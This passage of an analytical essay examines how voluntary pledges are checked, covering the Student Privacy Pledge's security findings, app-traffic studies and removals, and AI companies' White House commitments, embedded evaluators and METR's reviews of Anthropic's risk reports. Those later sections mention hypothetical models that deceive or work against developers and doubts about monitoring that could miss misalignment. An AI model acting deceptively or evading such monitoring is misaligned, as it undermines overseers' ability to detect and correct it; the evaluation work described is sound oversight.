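The two sponsors also wrote that public scrutiny makes the Pledge effective. Porterfield, who was providing that scrutiny, told the Times that people without training could not tell which signatories had reasonable security, "and that makes it hard to trust the pledge." The education blogger Stephen Downes reproduced the remark.

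By 6 March, Porterfield's count was down to eight of 121 signatories. EdSurge's *What Good Is Your Privacy Commitment If Your System Is Insecure* (2015) named all eight, including Code.org, Edgenuity and Raz-Kids. The count had been about 12, so perhaps a third of the offenders had fixed an elementary flaw after a national newspaper wrote about it. Raz-Kids, which the Times had singled out, still had the flaw. Comparing these counts is fairer than comparing the percentages, which fell from a fifth to 7%, because the 121 include companies with no login to test. Porterfield tested only signatories, so we can't tell from his figures whether they were more or less careful than the rest of the industry.

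### The 2022 comparison of apps

Internet Safety Labs, a non-profit in San Diego that tests software, made the one large comparison between signatories' apps and others. It drew a random sample of 13 schools in each state and the District of Columbia and listed 1,722 apps that those schools required or recommended. It tested 1,357 of these apps by recording their network traffic and identifying the ready-made software components in each. LeVasseur and Doern (2023), in *2022 K12 Edtech Safety Benchmark Findings Report 2*, then separated out the apps whose makers had signed the Pledge.

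An app received the worst of three scores, "Do Not Use", if it met any one of several conditions, including carrying any advertising, sending traffic to Facebook, Amazon, Twitter or Adobe, or containing a component from a registered data broker. The researchers also recorded retargeted advertisements, which rely on information collected about the user on another site.

| Group of apps | Number of apps | "Do Not Use" | Retargeted ads |
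|---|---|---|---|
| All apps | 1,710 | 61.9% | 9.7% |
| All Pledge apps | 321 | 68.9% | 13.1% |
| School-branded apps | 412 | 85.0% | 11.7% |
| School-branded Pledge apps | 163 | 98.2% | 19.8% |
| Other apps | 1,298 | 54.6% | 8.9% |
| Other Pledge apps | 158 | 38.6% | 2.1% |

In the full sample, apps from signatories did worse than average, which surprised LeVasseur and Doern. At FPF's suggestion, they removed "community engagement platforms", mostly apps that carry the name of a school or district and give families news and schedules. The remaining Pledge apps did much better than average. Education Week (2023) reported the favourable result, that apps with pledges or certifications had better ratings overall.

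There are decent reasons for removing the school-branded apps. Most had few downloads, and a few developers made a large share of the apps. Apptegy and Blackboard each supplied dozens of near-identical apps to different districts, so one bad decision by a developer could be counted dozens of times. The researchers also counted the iPhone and Android versions of an app separately.

But apps that districts commission under their own names are clearly school products, and LeVasseur and Doern removed them only after seeing the result. These apps made up just over half of all the Pledge apps, compared with a quarter of the whole sample. Among them, signatories' apps did worse than apps with no pledge or certification, 77.8% of which scored "Do Not Use" and 6.4% of which had retargeted ads. The excluded figures are the relevant ones for a parent whose district has its own app. LeVasseur and Doern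 urged the Pledge to exclude such apps until their makers had made them safer.

The favourable result also needs correcting. The researchers couldn't test 38.6% of the remaining Pledge apps, usually because an app required a school login, cost money or didn't work. For all the remaining apps, the figure was 26.5%. An untested app cannot score "Do Not Use", so the higher untested share makes the Pledge group look better. Among the apps they did test, about 63% of the Pledge apps got this worst score, against 74% of the whole group, which reduces the gap from 16 points to 11.

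A bad score also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The Pledge let companies use outside vendors, so traffic to Amazon may have been allowed. Retargeted ads come closest to something the Pledge prohibited, and the percentages imply that about 34 apps had them, all but two school-branded. But the Pledge's clause concerned information collected through the school service, and a retargeted ad may draw on what a child did elsewhere. The researchers also tested only the public versions of apps, and a school's version may carry no ads. The findings would have justified a question from FPF about each of these apps, but the FTC would have needed more evidence to prove a violation.

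LeVasseur and Doern suggest that certification works better than a pledge at eliminating retargeted ads. Certifiers are supposed to examine how a product behaves, although the researchers did not confirm that they do. With school-branded apps excluded, none of the certified apps had retargeted ads, compared with 2.1% of the Pledge apps. That difference means little because only about 68 certified apps could be tested. If their true rate were also 2.1%, a sample of that size would contain no apps with retargeted ads about a quarter of the time. In the full sample, none of the certified apps had retargeted ads, compared with 13.1% of the Pledge apps, a difference that is harder to dismiss.

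Outside the school-branded group, 73.8% of apps certified under COPPA's FTC-approved "safe harbor" programmes still scored "Do Not Use". One would expect this if certifiers removed the behavioural advertising that COPPA restricts and paid less attention to everything else.

### When the traffic contradicts the paperwork

Keith and colleagues compared each app's documents with its network traffic. Utah's standard contract includes a checklist on which the vendor marks each kind of data it will collect, such as names, grades or disability information. The researchers created a profile of a pupil under 13, used each app for 15 to 20 minutes, and recorded what data left the device and where it went.

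Of the 85 apps with a standard contract, 44 collected at least one kind of data that the contract did not allow. About 36% of apps shared data with advertising companies, and one shared it with 54 of them. The study gives no separate rate for Pledge signatories, but it is relevant to the Pledge because FPF's check relied on companies' documents to describe their products accurately. The Utah contracts were far more specific than a privacy policy, and about half of them did not match the data the apps collected.

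A wrong checklist was not necessarily dishonest, since whoever filled it in may not have known what the app collected, or the company may have updated the app later. A few vendors had signed contracts without marking any data, so anything their apps collected counted as a violation. Of 36 vendors, 20 told the researchers that their school or student versions carried no targeted advertising or no advertising at all. Consumer Reports' *Student Tracking and the College Board* described a similar mismatch at the College Board, a signatory, after a review of its website traffic showed sharing that appeared to violate the College Board's own policies.

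The Utah researchers sent each vendor its results and offered to remove its name from the published report if it explained or corrected the problem. Vendors that ignored the offer were named. Most vendors responded well, some by signing a new contract and others by changing how the app was set up, although the correspondence took another ten months. A new contract may simply have widened the list of data the vendor was allowed to collect, which would make the contract accurate without giving pupils any more privacy.

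### What stayed inside the companies

Traffic tests can't show what happens to data after it reaches the vendor's server. A tester can see that a pupil's name and reading scores went to the vendor, but not whether the vendor deletes them in June, adds them to a profile or passes a copy to a business partner. When a test shows data going to another company, the tester often can't tell whether that company is the vendor's contractor or a buyer. Keith and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly and advised Utah to ask vendors for lists of their contractors.

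Many of the Pledge's commitments, including those on retention, profiles, vendors' obligations and most of the security programme, cover conduct that outsiders cannot confirm from a policy or a traffic log. They would need access to databases, contracts and staff, and the Pledge gave nobody a right to that.

The public learned how signatories handled data internally largely through accidents. Naviance, a college-planning service that signed the pledge, reported at least three data breaches in 2019, one involving 12,000 students in Pennsylvania, according to Schwarz. THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) reports that after a breach at Illuminate Education, districts disclosed that its software held details of students' disabilities and emotional states and whether they were homeless.

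Data breaches are a poor way to check whether companies are keeping the pledge. They reveal only companies that were attacked and noticed, and these can include well-run ones. If a signatory broke its promise by keeping every student record for ten years, that would not come to light this way unless someone stole the records.

### Who chose to sign

Even if the 2022 figures for apps without a school's name are right and signatories' products protected privacy better, the Pledge may have had no effect, because companies chose whether to sign. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) wrote in 2020 that most signed because they wished to be "thoughtful and conscientious about privacy". In a statement FPF published that year, ClassDojo said its existing commitment to privacy had made signing easy. Companies like that would probably have had better apps anyway.

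A hypothetical example shows how effective a pledge can look even when it changes nothing. Suppose there are 100 careful companies, 10% of which run targeted ads, and 100 careless ones, 50% of which do. 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones sign a pledge, and none changes its practices. Among the 100 signatories, 18 run targeted ads (8 careful and 10 careless), compared with 42 of the 100 companies that didn't sign. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that signatories were less than half as likely to run such ads.

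The bias can also go the other way. A company with a bad reputation has the most to gain from a pledge logo, and Obama's threat to publicise the companies that had not signed may have led some to sign more out of fear of being named than concern for student data. In that case, signatories could still look worse than average even if the pledge improved their conduct.

None of these studies shows whether signing the Pledge changed how companies behaved. Pfeffer-Gillett and Porterfield looked only at signatories. LeVasseur and Doern compared signatories with other companies at one point in time, without adjusting for company size, product type or earlier behaviour, and cautioned that they were not evaluating whether pledges work. A second round of tests might have shown whether apps improved after their makers signed. But in February 2026, ten months after the Pledge ended, LeVasseur was still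 presenting the 2022 results in *Testimony for Vermont H.650*.

A better study would have tested the same app before and after its maker signed, and compared the change with that in similar apps whose makers signed later or never. Researchers have tracked members and non-members over time in this way for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. FPF was unusually well placed to arrange such a study because it handled more than 1,000 applications, each with a date and a set of policies, and many came from companies that did not end up on the list. Testing app traffic at application and again a year later, even for 50 companies, would have provided better evidence about the Pledge's effect than any existing study.

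## What outside checks found about AI companies

Wang and colleagues assessed all 16 companies that made the 2023 promises to the White House on each of the eight commitments. This was a smaller job than checking the student data pledge. They worked from what the companies had written about themselves, as FPF did when it reviewed an application. Since then, a few outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms the companies set or negotiated.

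### How the companies scored on the White House list

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions each, for a total of 480 scores. For each score, they searched the company's blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety framework, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They counted only what companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked, and 0 otherwise.

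Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team then settled the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous because about half the scores were 1, so two people guessing in those proportions would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

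OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of the 30 questions), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). No other company scored above 53.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The reported average varies only slightly, from 52% or 53% in preprint versions to 53.3% in the conference paper's results section and 54% in its abstract. The individual scores in the paper average 52.5%.

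Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The three criteria were whether a company described its cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two criteria, and no company met all three.

The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible. Sixteen companies could each earn up to three points, for a total of 48. An average of 22.9% would require 11 points, but only five companies earned any, and none earned more than two, so the total cannot exceed ten. An average of 17% requires eight points, which fits if Amazon and Google earned one each and the other three earned two each.

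The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%. But half of them made no audio or image models, and many got full marks for that reason alone. Leaving out the four questions on this subject for those eight companies lowers the overall average from about 53% to about 49%.

Some of the other points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies earned points for reporting their models' capabilities, which is normal advertising, and for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, since they had agreements that let the institute test their models.

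### What a zero means

A zero could mean that a company had done nothing, or that it had done what it promised but not published the evidence. The study therefore measures disclosure as well as conduct. Suppose one company does 24 of the 30 things and publishes evidence for 12 of them, while another does 15 and publishes evidence for them all. The first scores 40% and the second 50%, although the first did more of what it promised.

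Only one of the White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero on another commitment may still have kept it. On model weights, it may also have had good reason to say nothing, because describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three questions on weights, so the others could probably have said more.

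The scores can also be too high. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so a newspaper investigation showing that a company had broken a promise would not have lowered its score. They also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

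The researchers rejected some of the companies' claims. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, towards the commitment on vulnerabilities, but didn't state in its documents that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. The researchers had already given credit for that under public reporting, so they gave none here.

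The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same self-selection problem makes the student data pledge hard to assess. Large companies can also afford to hire more people to write safety documents.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each part of it, to show whether signing changed anything. They single out Anthropic for a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments, but add that such a page doesn't show that the actions were sufficient.

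### Deadlines, elections and regular indexes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, found that twelve of the 20 signatories had published safety frameworks by March 2025, the month after the Seoul deadline. Mistral AI and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI met the deadline with a draft and said it would publish an updated version within three months, but took about six. Most signatories therefore kept a promise that had a deadline and required a published document, but the count does not measure the frameworks' quality.

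Technology companies' promises about the 2024 elections were harder to check. The companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in Munich that February, and 27 companies eventually joined. The accord didn't require outside verification, so when the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed the results in 2025, it had to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts.

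The White House scores don't count anything published after 2024, but two regular indexes have since covered some of the same companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has some of the same authors as the White House study, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the questions also changed, so part of the drop may be due to a harder test. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C-plus, and five of the eight companies got a D or D-minus.

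### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

All of these scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to reveal. Outside experts who tested the models themselves often got access only to the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and the model could already do serious harm at that stage. The danger also depends on things that a test of the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

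In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their duties would include checking that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, a job that nobody had under the student data pledge. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also committed companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators but apparently did not specify how much access they would get.

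Anthropic acted within about a month. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto METR's publications. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

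OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

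This doesn't yet prove that OpenAI broke Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, and OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought it plausibly met the White House accord, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Outsiders could make that comparison within days because the assessors were free to publish their terms.

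### Who pays, who may redact and who may publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with the older terms under which METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2026.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's team inside Anthropic | Transluce inside OpenAI |
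|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | Employee-like, for six people | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Payment | None | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any part | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

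The evaluators refuse payment, which removes an obvious reason to please the company. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR and Transluce still depend on the companies for access they can't get elsewhere, and they can't do this kind of work without it.

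OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

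The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most important restriction in Transluce's agreement. Transluce will see at least one such model. If it finds that this model deceives its users and the released models do not, it can tell OpenAI's board committee but not the public. Yet one of the main arguments for working inside the company was that some of the worst risks arise before release.

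Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking at training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo plans two public reports, one of which will cover internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

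Apollo also accepted a rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, limiting what it can publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer says the company skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way, such as from test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes a broken promise harder to report when the only evidence is what someone said.

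The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to an outside check.

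### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months before its team began working inside the company. Anthropic publishes these reports to explain how dangerous it believes its models are. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of the February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research (METR, 2026). METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey about use of the model, with imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

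The miscounted answer was a small mistake, but a reader of the published report could not easily have found it. Someone outside the company had to compare the summary with the survey results to find it.

Anthropic published its second report in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automated filters, that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

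METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but the reviewers worked under the older terms. They used only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

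Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities that they could use covertly, that the misalignment the company knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch some of what remained. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Their main reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

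The evaluators could not confirm that the models were aligned. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An example with invented figures shows how much doubts about the methods matter. Suppose that before any assessment there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The assessment rates the risk as low in 90% of cases where it is low, but also in 60% of cases where it is high. After a low rating, the chance that the risk is high falls only to about 14%. If the assessment rated only 5% of high-risk cases as low, the chance would fall to about 1%.

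On 5 November METR published two more documents, this time after seeing a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. That bears on whether a company applies its own safety framework correctly, although "plausible" is well short of a finding that Anthropic had misapplied its framework.

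METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern because the assessment was about what speeds up AI research. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts, who might have interpreted it differently, cannot see it.

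Redactions caused less trouble in an earlier METR project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with all four companies taking part. Apart from cases that METR marked in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Redactions therefore do not necessarily undermine a report, and METR's right to disclose them helps readers see whether a report has minor cuts or has lost most of its evidence.

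### Whether METR is independent enough

Readers who can't see the evidence behind an evaluation have to trust the evaluator, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they should not trust METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. He also considers its staff too small for the job.

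METR's published reports are some evidence that it was not just trying to please Anthropic. In May and again in October, it told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it questioned whether the company had already passed one of its own thresholds. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall rating every time. It may have done so because the ratings were right, but its reports alone are not enough to tell.

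Gyges' objection about power is harder to answer. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away, because the supervisor's authority comes from the state. California's SB 53, which has required large developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a safety framework, does not require outside verification. If METR found that Anthropic had broken an important promise, it could say so publicly, but Anthropic could then end its access.

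## Removal of companies by the pledge's sponsor

FPF's main sanction against a signatory was to remove it from the public list. FPF first did so in August 2022, almost eight years after the pledge launched. The only other known removal came in 2025.

### How FPF handled a complaint

The original Pledge had no clause on removal, so FPF developed its own procedure. It explained parts of it in 2020, in *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements and Supports Better Privacy*, and other parts in notices about particular companies. Put together, the steps were roughly these:

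1. Someone complained about a signatory, or FPF learned of a problem from the news.
2. FPF analysed the issue and asked the company about its policies and practices.
3. The company had time to answer. By 2025 FPF had a "standard 30-day review period", although one earlier review took about a year.
4. If a practice conflicted with the Pledge, FPF tried to persuade the company to change it. In the meantime it could mark the company "under review".
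5. A company that made the change kept its place. FPF could remove one that refused, or that did not answer.
6. FPF could then refer the company to the FTC and state attorneys general.

FPF depended on the company's cooperation for most of this because it could ask questions but not force answers. Most complaints probably ended at the fourth step, out of public view. The 2020 post gives the number of applications and signatories but not of complaints, so it is hard to judge how often a private conversation solved the problem.

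### The College Board

The College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT college admissions test, was the first signatory whose status FPF is known to have changed. In 2018 the New York Times found that it was one of several organisations selling access to data from student surveys. On 30 July, the Future of Privacy Forum (2018) and SIIA marked it as "under review". The College Board told them it was immediately changing its policy to stop colleges and other partners from passing the data on.

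FPF restored the College Board to active status a year later, according to *Illuminate Ed Pulled from ‘Student Privacy Pledge’ After Massive Data Breach*, a report on a later case by the education news site The 74. FPF explained in *The College Board’s Student Privacy Pledge Status* that it had confirmed the new policy, and that the College Board had taken steps to make its partners follow the policy and had appointed a chief privacy officer.

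These were real changes, and the College Board stayed bound by the Pledge. But FPF's stated reasons covered only what partners did with the data after receiving it. FPF did not address whether the College Board had broken the Pledge by charging for the data, as EFF had argued in 2017. Several months after the reinstatement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the College Board sold test takers' names to colleges for 47 cents each.

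In July 2020, Consumer Reports set up accounts for three imaginary students on the College Board's website and recorded the traffic. The site sent each student's username and a unique ID number to seven companies that profit from advertising, including Facebook, Google and Snapchat. In its privacy policy, the College Board classed usernames as personal information, which it promised not to share with advertising services. A news site then showed one imaginary student an advertisement for financial advice, which Consumer Reports traced to an ID that Yahoo had set on the College Board's site.

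The College Board replied that it used these platforms to deliver its own messages and that none of them paid it. Within a week of hearing from Consumer Reports, it stopped sending usernames to most of the companies, but it still sent them to Adobe and kept the tracking cookies. Consumer Reports thought the site appeared to break the Pledge's commitments on sharing, targeted advertising and clear disclosure. FPF said it was looking into the findings. Two years later, The 74 reported that the College Board was still in good standing.

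In February 2024 the College Board agreed to pay New York State a $750,000 penalty to settle allegations by the state's attorney general and education department. The settlement was based on Education Law 2-d, a New York student privacy statute, and not on the Pledge. *College Board Settles for $750,000 Penalty for Sharing and Selling Student Data* (2024), a note by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first major settlement under that law against a service provider or contractor.

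In a press release that the education blogger Ravitch (2024) reprinted in *New York State Wins $750,000 from College Board for Selling Student Data*, the state accused the College Board of collecting data when students sat its exams in school, then licensing it to colleges and scholarship programmes. *College Board Agrees to Settle with the New York Attorney General*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reports that the state found the College Board had improperly disclosed the data of more than 237,000 students in 2019 alone. FPF reinstated the College Board at about that time. The College Board (2024) said it had ended the practice for in-school tests in New York in 2022, before the investigation and at the education department's request.

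The $750,000 penalty was small for the College Board, which took in over $1 billion in 2018. At 47 cents a name, it would earn that much by selling each of those 237,000 names about seven times. But the settlement also restricted what the College Board could do with data from New York schools, and FPF could not have imposed the penalty or the restrictions. The FTC might not have been able to act at all because it appears to lack jurisdiction over a non-profit like the College Board, as Consumer Reports pointed out.

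### Illuminate and PowerSchool

Illuminate Education sold software that schools used to track grades, attendance and behaviour. Intruders had access to its systems between 28 December 2021 and 8 January 2022, and THE Journal estimated that the breach affected three million students. FPF asked Illuminate whether it had encrypted all student information in storage and in transit. *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge* reports that the company "would not state" that it had, and that public information appeared to confirm that it had not.

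FPF said that a failure to encrypt would violate two commitments, the promise of a "reasonably designed" security programme and the promise to "comply with applicable laws". New York law explicitly requires encryption, so the second promise gave FPF a definite standard that the Pledge's own wording on security lacked.

FPF did not mention the Pledge's limits on keeping data, although some schools told families that the stolen records included those of pupils enrolled up to nine years earlier. Some districts may have wanted Illuminate to keep old records, but FPF had good reason to ask about them.

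FPF referred the case to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York. An Illuminate spokesperson told The 74 that the company was disappointed and remained committed to protecting student data. By then, New York City had already told teachers to stop using Illuminate's products, and the state education department had opened an investigation on 1 April. Losing the country's largest school district as a user probably hurt Illuminate much more than removal from the pledge.

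PowerSchool's case was similar. The company makes the student information systems in which many districts keep their main records, and in early 2025 it confirmed that an intruder had stolen students' and teachers' personal information. In *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, FPF said that PowerSchool appeared not to have used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, on the account the intruder used, and that this would "potentially violate" the security commitment. FPF contacted PowerSchool several times, got no further information within 30 days, and removed the company from the pledge. Unlike the notice on Illuminate, this one does not mention a referral to any authority.

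In July 2025, PowerSchool responded to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) with a letter containing dated security commitments. Later that year it joined a White House pledge on AI education, and its announcement said it served 90 of the 100 largest American school districts. Its removal from the Pledge does not seem to have done it much commercial harm. FPF retired the Pledge in April 2025, so PowerSchool would soon have lost its listing anyway.

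In both cases FPF acted after a widely reported breach, and the company's refusal to answer was decisive. Self-regulatory bodies often act on such refusals. In 2019, for example, two advertising industry watchdogs referred an app developer to the FTC because it would not take part in their review (BBB National Programs, *Self-Regulatory Watchdogs Refer App Developer HyperBeard to Federal Trade Commission*, 2019).

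Silence can still be the sensible choice for the company. Doug Levin, who runs a non-profit on school cybersecurity, told The 74 that Illuminate was "clearly in legal jeopardy" and probably feared that its statements would be used against it. If Illuminate had not encrypted the data, it could have answered FPF only by admitting this or by committing a new deception. If it refused to answer, FPF could only remove it from the pledge and tell the authorities, who already knew about the breach.

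### What two removals in ten years can mean

Two removals among the 498 companies on the Future of Privacy Forum's list is a rate of 0.4%, but the number of companies on the list varied. The Forum's *FPF Responds to the FTC's COPPA Policy Statement*, from a few months before Illuminate's removal, puts it at nearly 250. If the list averaged 300 companies over the decade, there was one removal for every 1,500 years of membership, and a company that stayed for all ten years had about a 0.7% chance of being removed.

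The available evidence makes it unlikely that the rate was this low because nearly all signatories kept their promises. Pfeffer-Gillett had concluded from signatories' own policies that noncompliance might be prevalent. FPF removed none of the eight signatories that EdSurge had named for unencrypted logins, although some may have fixed the problem at its request. FPF may have persuaded violators to change, or it may have missed most violations or let them pass.

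Naviance also stayed on the list after its data breaches of 2019. Schwarz complained in The Hill that it was still there almost a year later, with "not even probation". Its security may have been reasonable, but three breaches in a year justify questions at least as much as a newspaper article does.

Suppose that one signatory in 20, or about 25 companies, committed a serious violation. The two companies that FPF removed would then be 8% of the violators. A company deciding whether to break a promise would also have to consider the chance that FPF would demand a correction, but it could usually avoid removal by cooperating.

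### The case for and against removal

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was reluctant to remove companies. It argued in the 2020 post that removal could leave users with less protection, because a former signatory "would not be bound by the Pledge's promises for future activities". When FPF retired the Pledge, it added that companies remained bound for data they had collected while they were signatories. On that view, if FPF removed a company at the end of 2022, the Pledge would still protect a reading score collected in 2021, but not one collected in 2023.

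The argument is fair as applied to the removed company, particularly in a state with weak privacy laws, but it overlooks the other signatories. Suppose a removed company holds data on 100,000 pupils and breaks a promise about data it collects later. If its removal leads just one other company of the same size to keep that promise when it otherwise wouldn't have, as many pupils gain as lose. That seems plausible, since hundreds of companies would see the removal. The argument also applies to every violation, however serious, so it cannot explain why FPF removed Illuminate and kept others.

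Levin told The 74 that FPF had considered removing a company only when national media covered its practices. He thought FPF had dropped Illuminate to protect itself and the Pledge's other members, and he did not expect stricter enforcement to follow. The timing is consistent with his explanation. The breach came to light in January 2022 and New York City gave its count of affected students in March, but FPF did not act until August, after a New York Times report on 31 July.

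Press attention alone was not enough to get a company removed. EFF's complaint against Google was national news, and FPF defended Google within a day. The College Board also kept its place after the Consumer Reports investigation. Google and the College Board both gave some explanation of their practices, while Illuminate would not answer FPF's main question and PowerSchool gave FPF no further information. Levin could not have known about cases that FPF settled privately, so his claim is better supported for removals than for FPF's work as a whole.

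FPF could already partly solve the problem it described by marking a company as "under review," which warns schools while leaving the company bound by all of its promises. FPF did this to the College Board in 2018, and the College Board changed its policy. There is no sign that FPF marked the College Board again in 2020, or that it marked Naviance.

### Who paid FPF

Critics also attributed FPF's leniency to its funding. Consumer Reports called FPF "industry-funded" and The 74 called it "Big Tech-funded". Google was one of FPF's funders in 2015, when FPF rejected the complaint against the company. The 74 disclosed that the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook's founder and his wife, supported both FPF and The 74. SIIA, a trade association, also depends on companies for its income.

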